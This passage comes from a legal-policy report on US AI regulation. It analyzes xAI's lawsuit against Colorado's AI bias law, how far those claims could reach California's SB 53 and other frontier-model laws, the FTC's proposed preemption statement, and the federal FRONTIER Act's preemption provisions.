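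The department's theory would affect more than Colorado's law, because federal employment law also bans unjustified disparate impact. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a concurrence that the Supreme Court would eventually have to decide whether that federal rule is consistent with equal protection. So the claim is not frivolous, but a ruling that accepted it in full would put decades of federal law in doubt. It would also threaten Illinois's HB 3773, but not the Texas act, which bans only intentional discrimination.

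### Where the case stands

No court has ruled on any of these claims. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which tracks the docket, showed the case still on hold as of November 16, 2026, with no motion for an injunction. The magistrate judge's April 27 order granted a joint request, though Scace described it as a temporary restraining order. Weiser, who had called the 2024 bill "really problematic", agreed not to enforce it for the time being.

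The order bars Weiser from starting an investigation or any other enforcement for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. It also covers any replacement passed in the 2026 session. The text is not limited to one company, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported it as a general pause, although Cooper and colleagues described it as protecting xAI. xAI has 28 days to file its request once the state finally adopts the rules that implement the act. If the adoption on November 19 counts, the deadline is December 17. If the court then ruled on March 31, 2027, an employer could not face enforcement for violations of SB 26-189 from January 1 to April 14.

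xAI will probably have to amend its complaint, because most of what it attacked no longer exists. SB 26-189 has no duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, so it's hard to see what would remain of the Justice Department's case. The draft that led to the replacement was already public on March 17, more than three weeks before xAI sued, and it left out the disputed provisions, Rocky Mountain Voice reported. Squire Patton Boggs attributes the push for a replacement partly to outside pressure.

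xAI could still challenge the new notices and developer documents as compelled speech. That would be a weaker claim than before, because a statement that a lender used a particular tool is much closer to plain fact than a company's assessment of its own bias. xAI could also probably escape most of the act through the exclusion for chat tools, if it gave up the uses in hiring and lending that it described to the court.

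### Which theories could reach a frontier law

Nobody seems to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act. Cooper and colleagues' account of the litigation in April mentions two xAI lawsuits, neither against a frontier law, and Broadband Breakfast's November review of federal attempts at preemption describes only the Colorado case. Neither was a full search of court records, and most of the duties in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect. Still, SB 53 has applied since January, and xAI is a frontier developer willing to sue states.

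| Claim against Colorado's 2024 act | What it attacked | Does SB 53 have the same feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal protection | Duties on disparate impact; diversity exemption | No |
| Viewpoint discrimination | Different treatment of favored and disfavored outcomes | No |
| Forced changes to outputs | Duty of care over what a model produces | No; developers choose their own safeguards |
| Compelled disclosure | Statements about bias to the public and the state | Yes, about catastrophic risk |
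| Vagueness | Key terms | Partly; "loss of control" has no definition |
| Interstate commerce | Duties on out-of-state companies | Yes |

The Justice Department's theory cannot be applied to SB 53, which does not mention race or sex and does not require a model to give any particular answer. A challenge to the law's disclosure requirements is a more serious threat, because much of what a large developer must publish about catastrophic risk is prediction. A challenger could reuse xAI's argument that a forecast is not purely factual, and could add that people disagree sharply about whether AI threatens catastrophe. A challenger could also reuse xAI's argument that a state has little need to compel information that companies already publish, since the major developers were publishing safety frameworks before SB 53.

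Two of xAI's other arguments against Colorado's law are weaker against California's. Colorado could buy access to a chatbot and test it for bias, but California can't test a model that a developer uses only internally, so reporting may be the only practical way for the state to learn of the danger. California's interest in preventing mass death is also harder to dispute than Colorado's interest in one definition of fairness. The requirement to report incidents is probably less vulnerable to challenge than the requirement to publish frameworks, because the reports go confidentially to a state agency and mostly state what happened.

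The best guide so far to how a challenge to SB 53 might fare is xAI's lawsuit against another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025 and appealed to the Ninth Circuit after the district court refused to block the law. In a brief supporting California, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization, argued that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that require companies to give accurate information about commercial products. The Ninth Circuit's decision will bind federal courts in California, where a challenge to SB 53 would most likely begin. If xAI wins on broad grounds, SB 53's publication requirements will be vulnerable, even though SB 53 is a different kind of law from Colorado's.

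The commerce argument threatens New York and Illinois more than California. The five developers that MultiState expected the RAISE Act to cover are all based in California, so SB 53 mostly regulates companies in their home state, while New York and Illinois require Californian companies to report on work done elsewhere. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork sold in the state, nearly all of which came from other states, so a law is not invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere. The three states also copied from one another's laws, which keeps the burden low. Illinois's audit requirement would be easier to attack because it adds an unusual cost, but that cost is the same wherever the developer is based.

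### Whether a combined act would be more exposed

If Colorado's 2024 act had included a frontier AI chapter like SB 53, that chapter would probably have survived a final judgment accepting the equal protection claim. Courts normally strike down only the invalid provisions and leave the rest, provided the rest can work alone.

The frontier safety chapter might not have remained enforceable in the meantime. The April order identifies the law by its bill number, so a similar order would have stopped Weiser from enforcing any of its chapters. The parties could have written an exception for frontier safety, but xAI would have had no reason to offer one because it would have been subject to that chapter.

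The danger increases the more closely a statute combines the two kinds of law. xAI argued that Colorado's law based "nearly all of its substantive requirements" on its definition of algorithmic discrimination, and it cited a Utah case in which a federal judge took seriously the argument that a flawed definition can invalidate every section that depends on it. If one definition of risk covered both biased decisions and weapons, a ruling against the part about bias could also leave a developer with no enforceable duty to assess weapons risks. Connecticut's SB 5 is much less exposed because its sections on employment and on frontier developers have separate definitions. Separate definitions therefore give most of the protection that separate statutes do, except against an order or a repeal that covers the whole act.

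### The Federal Trade Commission's statement

Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when that authority lets it override state AI laws. For example, a lender's model might predict more defaults in one neighborhood, and a state law might push the lender to change the scores. The theory is that if the original scores were accurate, the changed ones are false, and giving them to customers is deception, which federal law forbids. The lender then couldn't obey both laws, so the federal one would prevail.

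The commission was due to issue the statement by March 11. On July 1 it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed version, under which a law like Colorado's act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", Broadband Breakfast reported. A court would have to infer the preemption. Colorado had already repealed its act by July.

EPIC told the commission that it "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That objection is strong because an agency's policy statement is only its own reading of a statute, and since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret statutes for themselves. The preemption theory is also weak in practice, because a lender that stops using zip codes in its model has not told the applicant anything untrue. If the FTC disagreed, the lender could disclose the change. The theory is stronger where a state requires a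 false answer, but neither Colorado act did.

The statement was still a proposal at the end of November. Even if the commission adopts it, the threat to the frontier laws is small because they don't require developers to change a model's answers. A developer might commit in its framework to making a model refuse questions about nerve agents, but the developer chooses that safeguard, and a refusal is not a false statement.

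### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress have targeted state laws on frontier AI safety. On June 4, 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the discussion draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* described this as narrower than the failed ten-year moratorium of 2025 and warned that companies would still need inventories of their AI tools, documents from vendors and risk reviews.

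Trahan's office said the draft would preempt California's AB 2013 and part of its law on watermarking AI content. It said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call noted that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Either way, a developer's state duties would lapse for three years and federal ones would replace them.

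On their face, the federal duties were at least as strict as the states'. The draft used the states' thresholds for revenue and harm, required published safety frameworks, and set penalties of up to $1 million a day. A developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, compared with at most $1 million under SB 53 if a court counted the delay as one violation. But the states would have given up the power to go further. After the Hugging Face breach a month later, for example, California would have had to wait until the three years ended to widen its definition of a reportable incident.

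Industry, civil society and labor groups all objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The sponsors then introduced its frontier provisions separately on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees. By mid-November it had eleven cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

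The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's work on a frontier model, including its internal use, if the work "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". No state frontier law gives an official that power.

Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state frontier laws. The effect depends heavily on what "new" means. If it means duties enacted after the federal law, SB 53 and its two successors would stay in force, but states could no longer strengthen them. If it means any duty beyond the federal ones, the federal law could preempt much of the existing state law. Illinois's audit requirement would probably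 be disputed, because the legislature enacted it in 2026 but no audit is due until 2028 or later.

Savings clauses would preserve rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, states' control of their own purchasing, and generally applicable laws, which should include ordinary civil rights law. Illinois's ban on discriminatory hiring tools, Colorado's notices to rejected applicants and New York City's audits would therefore survive. Colorado's requirement that software vendors document their decision tools for customers is the most vulnerable, because a vendor is a developer and the documents concern transparency. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of whether the savings clauses would hold if courts read "developer" broadly.

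The two federal campaigns differ because their backers have different goals. The administration objects to laws it considers ideological, such as those that impose disparate-impact duties. The bill's sponsors want one set of rules for a few companies that sell the same models everywhere, so frontier laws are the obvious ones to replace with a federal standard. The sponsors also needed votes from both parties, which gave them good reason to avoid civil rights law.

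Separate statutes do not protect against a clause like section 9(b), because Congress would preempt state law by subject. If Illinois had put its hiring rules and frontier duties in one act, section 9(b) would still block new frontier duties in that act and would not affect the hiring rules.

### From a ceiling to a floor

On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would use floor preemption, leaving more protective state laws in force. She is also widening incident reporting and adding disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

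Deadlines are easy to compare under a federal floor. If the floor required incident reports within 72 hours, it would override California's 15-day limit, but a state could still require reports within 24 hours. But if a state required reports within 24 hours only when someone was hurt, and federal law allowed 72 hours but also covered near misses, neither law would be clearly stricter. Congress could avoid some such disputes by having laws compared provision by provision, so that a state kept its shorter deadline for injuries and federal law covered everything else.

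It would also have to choose who makes the comparison, which Broadband Breakfast lists as an open question. If courts decide, a developer could sue each time a state strengthened its law. If a federal agency decides, an administration that considers state AI laws onerous would judge whether they are protective enough to stay in force.

From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats can pass a bill that sets a federal floor through the House without Republican votes, but they need four Republicans in the Senate to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. He may well veto such a bill, since his December order called for a federal framework that forbids conflicting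 state laws. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

With their new majorities, Democrats can stop broad preemption much more easily than they can pass a federal floor. That protects both kinds of state law from Congress for the next two years. Newly elected members such as Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and will enter the House in January, may also push for stronger federal rules on frontier models. Wiener has proposed transparency and safety requirements, independently verified standards, fines and whistleblower protections. Crowell & Moring lists civil rights among the new majorities' likely priorities too, but the frontier bills are further along.

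Congress has less control over the lawsuits. The Justice Department can bring an equal protection claim against Illinois without a new statute, and xAI can challenge a disclosure law without the administration's help. States may also pass more laws for them to challenge. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and that many of their candidates had promised to act on data centers and digital surveillance.
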